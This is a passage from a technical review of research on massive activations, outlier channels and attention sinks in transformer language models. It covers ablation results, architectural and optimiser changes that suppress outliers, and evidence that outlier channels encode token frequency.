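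*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can therefore lose the ability to write text and still rank four given answers fairly well.

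The paper also argues that some models, including LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, don't have this weakness, because zeroing their largest weights had no effect. But both LLaMA models collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations, so they probably do have critical weights that aren't among their largest.

Llama-3-8B stayed almost as accurate when Oh and colleagues kept only the five most active internal units in the layer that creates its massive activations. When they instead zeroed the gate and up-projection weights of only those five units, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 39.4%, about the level of guessing. The number of weights removed doesn't explain the damage, because the first test zeroed thousands of times as many.

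The number of critical units differs between models. Zeroing three noticeably reduced the Llama models' performance, whereas Mixtral-8x7B declined considerably only after the researchers zeroed 50, and even then it didn't break down completely.

Weights that a model can't function without may be a poor place to add new knowledge. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* trained only 4,096 super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, and accuracy on a science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though that result comes from a single run.

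### Channels that cover for one another

Removing outliers one at a time can make each look unimportant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tested this in Pythia-410m at training step 16,000. It zeroed a channel at the model's input and after every layer, so that no later block could restore it, and measured the average attention from all later tokens to the first token of a 256-token text.

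Removing any one of the three main sink channels lowered this average by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing random channels had almost no effect. The sink channels are therefore redundant, in that the others mostly compensate when one is removed.

Normalisation can produce part of this redundancy. At that step, the three channels held 55% of the sink token's squared norm. If they are equally large, removing one leaves the other two with 45%, because normalisation rescales the rest of the vector. Each separate removal therefore lowers the outliers' share by 10 points, or 30 in total, but removing all three together lowers it by 55. That is 1.8 times the sum, so other effects, such as the exponential in softmax, would have to account for the rest of the redundancy.

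The result comes from one text and an early checkpoint, and it concerns attention rather than the quality of predictions. But accuracy and loss show the same pattern in other models:

- In BERT, disabling channels 308 and 381 separately costs 3.1 and 11.3 points on MNLI, a total of 14.4. Disabling both costs 26.1.
- In the image model, the two separate losses on the 100-class task are 0.2 and 2.0 points, and the joint loss is 7.6.
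- In the largest GPT-2 that Kovaleva and colleagues tested, disabling one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

A small effect from a single removal therefore doesn't show that a channel is unimportant.

Further training can also undo a removal. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* zeroed the weights that write to the largest channel in a 51-million-parameter model, then resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. The massive activation grew back, even without weight decay.

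## Can a model be trained without outliers, and what does it lose?

Several groups have trained language models without massive activations, outlier channels, or both, and most of these models predict text about as well as ordinary ones. The clearest failures came when researchers blocked large values and gave the network no other way to get the same effect.

Training a model from scratch without outliers is a stronger test of their function than removing them afterwards, because the other weights can adapt to their absence. In a finished model, those weights have adapted to the outliers' presence, so removing the outliers can cause a collapse whatever their function. If a model trained without outliers performs just as well, they were at most one of several ways to perform that function. Worse performance is harder to interpret, because the change that prevented outliers may have harmed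 training for an unrelated reason.

### How a large channel rescales the others

Qiu and colleagues make the main case that outliers serve a useful function, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. They propose that a model uses the shared divisor in RMSNorm to control the size of its ordinary channels. Suppose 4,095 channels hold 0.2 and one outlier channel holds 50. After normalisation, the ordinary channels hold 0.25, whereas without the outlier they would hold 1. If the outlier grows to 100, they hold 0.13. An earlier block can therefore scale the rest of the vector up or down by changing a single value.

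The outlier is 62 after the division. RMSNorm then multiplies each channel by a learned weight, and a small weight can keep the outlier from swamping the next block. Qiu and colleagues found weights as small as 0.006 for outlier channels, compared with an average of about 1. A weight of 0.006 reduces 62 to 0.37.

They also prove a general bound. Let r be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector, λ_max the largest learned weight, and ελ_max the most that the outlier's own weight can be. Then:

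rms(output) ≤ λ_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the example, r is 0.97 and the bound is 0.25 if the other weights are all 1. The bound falls towards ελ_max as the outlier grows relative to the vector's other entries.

Attention sinks work in a similar way, with softmax in place of RMSNorm. In both cases, a large number affects the result mainly by increasing the divisor, and contributes little directly.

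Even an outlier with the same value in every token lets some information about the size of the ordinary channels pass through normalisation. Smaller learned weights could not do this, because they shrink every token by the same factor. If the ordinary channels hold 0.2 in one token and 0.4 in another, RMSNorm without an outlier turns both values into 1, and the difference in size disappears. With an outlier of 50 in both tokens, the results are 0.25 and 0.46. Whether models benefit from this is unknown, and Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling should help at all.

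### Capping large values during training

To test the idea, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each. The table lists some of the runs. The largest activation can be a massive activation or come from an outlier channel, though gated attention removes most of the massive activations and leaves mainly outlier channels.

| Training setup | Largest activation | Final loss |
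|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | Diverged |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping replaces any residual stream value above a threshold with the threshold. Training diverged early with a threshold of 100. With a threshold of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher than the standard model's, a 0.6% increase in perplexity. This difference could be chance, since there were no repeats with other seeds.

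Training could have diverged because a hard cap blocks the gradient through every value it cuts off, so the divergence doesn't show that a model needs values above 100. *TWEO* instead added a term to the training loss that discourages extreme activations. The largest values fell from over 10,000 to under 20, and the model performed comparably to an ordinary 16-bit model.

The gated models are also evidence that models don't need large values as such. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 allowed stable training and made the result only 0.003 worse. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from disturbing attention.

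### Gates in place of outliers

An attention gate multiplies the attention output by learned factors between 0 and 1, so a head can reduce its output without a sink. If sinks exist to turn heads down, as the no-op account holds, a gate should make them unnecessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several versions in 7-billion-parameter models, following the design in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025):

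| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the token's current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the token's current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the token's current vector, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned constants, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| From the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
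| From the token's starting vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates removed most of the sinks only when they responded to the token's current vector and acted on heads or channels separately. A constant gate can weaken a head overall but can't switch it off for one token and on for the next. These results are good evidence that sinks act as improvised gates.

Gated attention leaves the outlier channels in place, so Qiu and colleagues added a second gate after each normalisation layer. They call it GatedNorm:

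y = RMSNorm(x)

output = sigmoid(W_up · SiLU(W_down · y)) × y

In GatedNorm, W_down compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and W_up expands them into one gate per channel. The gates can shrink channels directly, without an outlier in the divisor. Together with gated attention, GatedNorm cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.013. It added only 3.7 million parameters, and the researchers made the feed-forward blocks slightly smaller to compensate.

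GatedNorm's lower loss probably came from the finer control that separate gates allow. A variant with a single gate for the whole vector shrank the outlier channels about as much, but its loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm, so removing the outliers had roughly no effect on loss.

PreAffine tests the rescaling account more directly. It multiplies each channel by a learned weight before RMSNorm computes the divisor, so an ordinary value can become large inside the normalisation layer without being large in the residual stream. In one channel, training raised this weight to 7.19 and lowered the usual weight, applied after normalisation, to 0.06. The channel's values therefore grew just before the division and shrank just after it. The design did not single out that channel or require this pattern, so the result supports the claim that training uses large channels to change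 the divisor.

GatedNorm also worked at a larger scale, in a mixture-of-experts model with about 25 billion parameters. Adding it to gated attention raised the average score on 11 tests from 52.7 to 54.8. More than a third of the gain came from one mathematics test, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. Conversion to 4 bits lowered the average by 1.2 points with GatedNorm, 1.5 with gated attention alone and 2.8 with PreAffine, which keeps the large values inside the normalisation layers.

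### Function or artefact?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that transformers do not need outliers. They say massive activations and attention sinks occur together because of where current models place their normalisation layers, and that training can suppress either one without making the model worse.

Their evidence is strongest for removing massive activations while keeping sinks. Adding a second normalisation layer to the output of each block lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The sink ratio barely changed, at 44.7%, and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8. The evidence for removing sinks while keeping massive activations is weaker, because the gates that removed sinks also removed massive activations. Only runs that left early positions out of the training loss lost their sinks but kept massive activations, and the measurement may have missed sinks in those runs.

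Both groups found that a gate can replace a sink, so their real disagreement is about normalisation. If outlier-driven rescaling is essential, a model should suffer when nothing can rescale the whole vector. Both tested this with DynamicTanh, which treats every channel separately:

DynamicTanh(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α, β and γ are learned. The two studies got very different results:

| | 2-billion-parameter study | 7-billion-parameter study |
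|---|---|---|
| Training text | 120 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Channels | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Head dimension | 256 | 128 |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Largest activation | 6,000 → 73 | 3,818 → 153 |
| Effect on prediction | Loss rose by 0.259 | Perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0 |

Rounding can't explain the conflict, since a rise of 0.259 in loss would have taken a perplexity of 10.1 to about 13.1. (It could hide a cost as small as the 0.006 from clipping, because one decimal place at this level corresponds to about 0.01 in loss.)

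Learning rate is a better candidate. In the smaller study, the DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate Qiu and colleagues tried and about a ninth of the standard model's. A rate that is too low raises the loss by itself. In the 7-billion-parameter study, using a quarter of the usual rate with ordinary RMSNorm raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of 0.16 in loss. Qiu and colleagues list no RMSNorm run at 0.0005, so it is unclear how much of the 0.259 comes from the rate and how much from the missing rescaling.

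Adding gates closed most of the gap between the DynamicTanh model and the matching RMSNorm model. With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model could train at the standard learning rate, though it did best at 0.002, and the gap fell to 0.084. Adding another gate after each DynamicTanh layer reduced the gap to 0.018. Some of that improvement may again come from the higher learning rate.

The two results are compatible if rescaling mainly helps a model to train at high learning rates. The larger study used a low rate for both designs, so training may never have become unstable. Models with the Outlier Protected block of He and colleagues predict well without that normalisation but need other changes to keep training stable, which fits this explanation. One could test it directly by training both designs over the same range of learning rates at both sizes.

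An outlier can do something useful in an ordinary model and still be unnecessary in a model with a gate, so calling outliers "essential" overstates their role, and calling them "artefacts" can mislead.

### An empty slot for attention

Gates reduce a head's output after softmax. Other designs change softmax itself, so that attention has somewhere to go besides a real token.

The most flexible version gives each head an extra key k′ and value v′, which are learned parameters and the same for every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues call these explicit attention biases. For a query q, the head's output becomes:

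output = Σ_j w_j v_j + w′ v′

The softmax computes the weight w′ from the score q · k′ / √d_h alongside the other scores, so a larger w′ makes the other weights smaller. The model therefore has a constant key and value from the start, whereas an ordinary model builds them with a massive activation.

The researchers trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with explicit biases. All three reached the same performance, but only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations. A sink token probably isn't enough because its keys and values still come from the residual stream, so the model still has to make that token's vector constant.

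GPT-OSS uses a simpler design, with one learned number b per head in the denominator:

w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

The share of attention that goes to exp(b) adds nothing to the output. This learned sink replaces attention sinks on real tokens, but the outlier channels remain. Because OpenAI didn't release an otherwise identical model with ordinary softmax, we can't tell from GPT-OSS what the learned sink improves or worsens.

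Softmax-1 fixes b at zero, so the denominator is 1 plus the usual sum. If 1,000 tokens all score −10, ordinary softmax still divides 100% of the attention among them, whereas softmax-1 gives them 4% in total. Kaul and colleagues tested it in *From Attention to Activation*, both with Adam and with OrthoAdam, their optimiser that applies Adam's scaling along rotated axes. These are their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

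| Training setup | Perplexity | Kurtosis at the first token | Kurtosis at other tokens | How often the first token gets the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 447 | 20 | 42% |
| Both | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Softmax-1 removed the attention sinks and brought the first token close to the level of the others, but it did not affect the outlier channels. OrthoAdam alone greatly reduced kurtosis at ordinary tokens but left most of the excess at the first token. The two kinds of outlier therefore have partly separate causes, and both changes were needed to remove them.

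At 1.4 billion parameters, the combination had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard model. Converting the weights to 4 bits raised the combination's perplexity to 13.6 and the standard model's to about 3,578.

The first token's activation vector must have become much shorter in this model. Its largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 56,798 to 182. Kurtosis wouldn't detect a large value that had been spread over many channels, but spreading can't fully explain this drop. If a value of 56,798 were spread evenly over 2,000 channels without changing the vector's length, each channel would still hold about 1,270.

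### Outlier-free training on a trillion tokens

Most of these experiments used small models or short runs. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and the usual outliers never appeared. They made three changes:

- Muon replaced Adam for most weights. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient G into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of its separate patterns, and uses UVᵀ for the update, so every pattern has equal strength. Unlike Adam, it does not scale weights one by one.
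- Each normalisation layer had one learned weight for all channels.
- A learned matrix after the embedding layer, and another before the final prediction, could spread large values over many channels. The embedding layer itself still used Adam, because Muon would have been slow there.

Shorter runs on 100 billion tokens show how much each change contributed. The last column uses 4 bits for the weights, the activations and the stored keys and values:

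| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | About 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | About 10,000 |
| Muon for all layers | 361 | 11.7 | About 800,000 |
| Muon and single-weight normalisation | 67 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon and embedding matrices | 703 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

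The full method did not measurably worsen the model's predictions. The model averaged 41.4 on ten tests, against 41.5 with Adam, and took about 2% longer to train.

Muon alone hardly reduced kurtosis. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, credits Muon with preventing extreme values, but these runs show that it must be combined with the other changes to do so. Kaul and colleagues found that OrthoAdam also depends on other changes. In shorter runs that combined it with softmax-1, kurtosis was 3 when the channels shared one normalisation weight and 381 when each had its own.

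Earlier experiments found outliers in models trained with Adam even when normalisation had no separate weights for each channel. In these experiments, outliers appeared with other optimisers when normalisation did have such weights. Adam and per-channel weights can apparently each set single channels apart from the rest, so preventing outlier channels may require removing both.

Attention sinks persisted in Park and colleagues' model, which used ordinary softmax. This is further evidence that sinks don't need extreme values in single channels. It is less clear whether they need large vectors, because the embedding matrices can spread a large feature over many channels, where kurtosis doesn't detect it. Spreading the feature is enough for 4-bit inference, but understanding its function requires knowing whether the large vector has gone or only changed direction.

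Other optimisers may have similar benefits. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* describes one that limits the size of each weight matrix and of its updates. The optimiser suppressed outliers and outperformed both AdamW and Muon on models including a dense one with 1.7 billion parameters.

### A protected channel for the answer

Another experiment suggests that outliers come back even when the architecture removes the need for them. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, started from the idea that the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work, which later blocks should be free to overwrite, and the final answer, which has to be preserved. If outliers result from the conflict between these two jobs, separating the jobs should remove them.

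Vemula therefore gave each token two vectors. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch vector D. An answer vector C can only accumulate:

C_new = C + c · P(D)

Here c is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts out copying D unchanged. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone. These are the results for models with 290 million parameters:

| Vector | Largest channel ÷ median channel | Size at first token ÷ average size |
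|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Residual stream with query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch vector D | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Answer vector C | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer vector C, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier appeared in the answer vector, in the same channel as the one in the scratch vector, and was concentrated at the first token. A penalty that discouraged additions to C made the outlier more concentrated. The outlier also reappeared in the 160-million-parameter model. Vemula concludes that outliers are functional and return in whichever vector the model uses for its predictions.

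The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The answer vector (C) is a running sum of mapped copies of the scratch vector (D), so an outlier in D can pass into C. The matching channel numbers fit this copying at least as well as they fit an independent need for an outlier in C. The design also kept softmax and normalisation, so the pressures that other studies link to outliers remained.

The outliers were also mild. Vemula's main measure averages each channel over all tokens, so it detects outlier channels better than it detects massive activations. In the ordinary model, the leading channel was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it didn't look like a massive activation. Relative to the median channel, the outlier in C was about as small as the one left by query-key normalisation, which Vemula counts as successful suppression.

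That comparison model supports the view that outliers are an artefact, because query-key normalisation removed the concentration at the first token with no clear drop in accuracy. But a small drop would have been hard to detect, because each setup had only one seed and perplexities at 290 million parameters ranged from 55.4 to 57.7. That is a spread of 0.04 in loss, about seven times the increase from clipping at 1,000 in the 2-billion-parameter runs.

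## What information do outlier channels carry?

So far, outlier channels have been linked most clearly to word frequency. In BERT, outlier channels tend to have larger values at common words. In several recent models, outlier channels in the last layer raise the scores of common next words. After fine-tuning, an outlier channel can also hold the answer to a classification task.

Massive activations can carry little information because they are nearly the same in every text, but outlier channels vary from token to token. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured each channel's share of the variance that remained after subtracting the channel's average over 2,048 tokens. The most variable channel accounted for about 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five together accounted for about 19%. If 4,096 channels all varied equally, each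 would account for about 0.02%. A few channels therefore vary a great deal, but these figures do not establish what the variation means or whether the model uses it.

### The frequency of the word being read

Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and compared the size of the values in its two outlier channels, 308 and 381, with how often each token occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation peaked at about 0.5, far above that of random channels. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the peak was 0.3. Even at 0.5, a linear relationship with token frequency accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

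In channel 381, the correlation with frequency is highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also does the most damage. In channel 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades later, but disabling the channel hurts BERT's word predictions most near the end. Frequency could therefore explain why BERT depends on channel 381, but it's a poor explanation for channel 308. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, also has one channel of each type.

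Tokens with large values in these channels also tend to receive attention from most other tokens. Puccetti and colleagues measured this over 1,500 passages and found a clear correlation in the middle layers, compared with roughly zero for random channels. In an example from layer 10, disabling both channels removed the columns of concentrated attention.

The correlation with token frequency is harder to interpret because BERT's attention sinks are often punctuation marks or special markers, which are among the most frequent tokens. A channel that marked attention sinks would correlate with frequency even if frequency itself had no effect on it. Leaving out the special markers did not change the overall trends, which suggests that they aren't the whole explanation, but the data still included punctuation.

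### Changing the training text

To test whether frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on different versions of the text. The first version had a separator after every sentence. The second had one only after every 256 tokens, which cut the number of separators roughly tenfold. The third kept the first version's separators but replaced many occurrences of common words with random rare ones, which made word frequencies more even.

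| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common words often replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

With flatter word frequencies, disabling the worst channel reduced performance by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 in the first model. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that uneven word frequencies contribute to outliers. They also point out that random replacements damage the text, and disabling a channel may do less harm to a model that has learned less. The experiment measures how much the model depends on a channel, not how large the channel's values are, so channels with large values could still have formed in the third model.

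The second model fits the frequency account less well. It had a tenth as many separators, yet the loss grew to 31.8 points. If common separators produced outliers, this model should have depended on its outlier less. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that it relied on its outlier more because it had only one, whereas the first model had two.

Evidence from other kinds of data is also mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, which they attribute to the models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. They did find outliers in an image model, which has no words, so uneven word frequencies can't be necessary for outliers in general. Word frequencies may influence what an outlier channel carries in a language model, while the optimiser explains why the information ends up in a single channel.

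### The frequency of the next word

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied information about the frequency of the word a model is about to predict, rather than the word it is reading. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and examined only the final vector in the last layer, from which each model predicts the next token.

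A value counted as extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1% across all channels and passages, and a channel counted as an outlier if its median value was extreme. By this rule, the models had between 4 and 38 outlier channels, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, so they are largely separate from the outlier channels that persist through a model's middle layers.

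The final vector h affects the prediction through the output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token t is the dot product of h with that token's row, and it splits into two parts:

score(t) = Σ_{j in outliers} h_j U_tj + Σ_{other j} h_j U_tj

Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. In the outlier channels, the entries of U often correlate strongly with how common each token is, whereas in most other channels the correlation is close to zero. A large positive or negative value in an outlier channel can therefore raise the scores of many common tokens at once, provided it has the same sign as their entries in that channel.

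An invented example with two outlier channels and two candidate words shows how this works. Suppose that the channels hold 10 and −8. The row for "the" has entries of 0.3 and −0.25 in these channels, and the row for "States" has 0.06 and −0.05:

- The outlier channels add 10 × 0.3 + (−8) × (−0.25) = 5 to the score of "the".
- They add 10 × 0.06 + (−8) × (−0.05) = 1 to the score of "States".

The other channels depend on the context:

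| | "the" | "States" |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier channels, in any context | 5 | 1 |
| Other channels after "the United" | 1 | 12 |
| Total after "the United" | 6 | 13 |
| Other channels in a vague context | 2 | 3 |
| Total in the vague context | 7 | 4 |

After "the United", "States" is still much more likely than "the", despite the push towards "the". In the vague context, the push determines which word is more likely. If these were the only two candidates, "the" would have a probability of 95% with the outlier channels and 27% without them.

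### How a rare word wins

A model could avoid predicting "the" in the wrong place in two ways. The outlier channels could change to lower the score of "the" whenever a rarer word fits better, or they could keep raising its score while the other channels outweigh them, as in the example.

Macocco and colleagues found the second pattern. In the passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", its 36 outlier channels still added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when the model predicted a common word. The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 channels raised its total score above that of "the". The same held on average for other words whose predictions didn't depend on the outlier channels, and for four of the other models.

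The outlier channels therefore act much like a constant added to each word's score. One source of the outliers is the final normalisation layer's bias, which is itself constant. In Pythia-12B, 39 entries of this bias are unusually large, and 20 of them fall on outlier channels. The normalisation weights and the last feed-forward block's down-projection also contribute.

If the push is nearly constant, most of the frequency information is in the output matrix rather than in how the channels vary between tokens. Each channel supplies a large number, and its column in the matrix determines which words become more likely. Setting the channels to their average values would test this, as it did for massive activations, but Macocco and colleagues only set them to zero.

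### Removing the last-layer channels

The effect of zeroing the outlier channels differed widely between models:

| Model | Outlier channels | Next-token accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outlier channels | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
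| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing the outlier channels lowered accuracy in the first five models and widened the range of tokens they predicted. Removing the same number of random channels changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. General damage might explain why BERT shifted towards common words, but these five models shifted towards rarer words, as expected if the outlier channels had been making common words more likely.

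The reverse test gives a similar result. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia-12B's outlier channels and zeroed everything else, the model predicted just 195 different tokens. About 41% of its predictions were "the" or "a", and 4.7% were correct overall. When they kept 36 random channels instead, the model predicted thousands of different tokens, and fewer than 0.1% of its predictions were correct.

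The other three models don't fit this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the contributions of the outlier channels nearly cancel, so removing them has little effect. These are the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. Sharing the matrix may make it harder to reserve a few channels for output frequency, though two models are too few to establish this. Removing the outlier channels from Stable LM reduced its accuracy but made it predict far fewer different tokens, so they must do something else. Last-layer outlier channels therefore often, but not always, bias a model towards common words.

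BERT's opposite shift probably involves a different mechanism, because the two experiments were very different. Puccetti and colleagues disabled two channels in all 12 layers of BERT, which fills in missing words. Macocco and colleagues zeroed channels only at the final step of models that generate text from left to right.

### When the push towards common words appears

Pythia-12B favoured common words before it relied on outlier channels to do so. At step 500 of 143,000, the model had one outlier channel, and removing that channel made no difference. Yet the model predicted only 667 different tokens and greatly overused words such as "the", "that" and "and".

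| Training step | Outlier channels | Of these, outliers in the final model | Accuracy | Accuracy without outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

Many outlier channels had appeared by step 4,000, but removing them at that point reduced performance by only 0.4 points. The drop grew to 3.3 points by step 16,000 and 8.7 by the end of training. Macocco and colleagues infer that training gradually concentrated an existing tendency in a few channels, which allowed the others to respond to context. The timing supports this, though it can't show that specialisation caused the other channels to improve.

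Pythia-12B's outlier channels changed more during training than the leading massive-activation channels of Pythia-410m, which had settled by about step 4,000. Only 11 of the 38 outlier channels that Pythia-12B had at that step were outliers in the finished model.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes units in the last feed-forward block of Pythia-410m that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions move towards the overall frequencies of tokens, and these units help control the size of that shift. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the units and the outlier channels may be parts of one mechanism, but nobody has shown that the units write to outlier channels.

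### One channel as a classifier

An earlier paper, *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023), claimed that outlier channels hold knowledge about particular tasks. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then used only the channel with the highest variance, choosing the answer by whether its value was above or below a threshold. They set the threshold on training examples and tested it on new ones.

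| Model | Average score, full model | Average score, one channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |

Using only one channel, GPT-2 scored 91.7 on film reviews, compared with 91.8 for the full model. Pythia-410M, also using one channel, kept its full score when judging whether a sentence answers a question. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 71.9 to 47.7, which is no better than guessing.

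These results show which channels reveal a fine-tuned model's answer, but they don't show where the model stores the knowledge that produced it. Fine-tuning pushes the final vectors of the two classes apart, and the difference can easily appear in a channel that already varies widely. The answer is not always clearest in the channel with the highest variance. In BERT, predictions from that channel alone scored 22% lower than the full model on the question task, while predictions from the channel with the fifth-highest variance scored only 0.6% lower. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT can learn such tasks nearly as well without its outlier channels.

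Work on larger models doesn't settle what information outlier channels carry. In *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), zeroing four outlier channels in T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, lowered average performance by 14.7 points. The equally large Flan-T5-XXL, which was further trained to follow instructions, lost only 1.4 points, from 88.3% to 86.9%. Zhao and colleagues say outlier channels encode critical knowledge, but ablation alone can't show that. They did not test whether a single channel is enough for classification, so Rudman and colleagues' finding has still been shown only in small models.

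### Directions that are active all the time

Information that a model needs constantly can lie along a direction that mixes many channels instead of in a single channel. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a large set of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Most latents are active on a small fraction of tokens and often have a recognisable meaning, such as a place or a topic. Others, called dense latents, are active on more than 10% of tokens, and many researchers suspected that these were artefacts of the method.

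Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested where dense latents come from in Gemma 2 2B. They removed all the dense directions from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they removed an equal number of ordinary directions instead, dense latents formed again. The dense directions therefore belong to the model's own activations.

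Many dense latents come in opposite pairs. A latent can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two to describe a quantity that can go either way along a line. The researchers then identified six types:

- **Position latents** follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The sentence and paragraph types occur mainly in early layers.
- **Meaningful-word latents** separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
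- **Context-binding latents** stay active over long stretches and seem to follow the current subject. One pair distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
- **Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25.
- **Nullspace latents** lie in directions that the output matrix almost ignores, and some of them control how confident the prediction is.
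- **Principal-component latents** rebuild the single direction along which the activations vary most. Their function is unclear.

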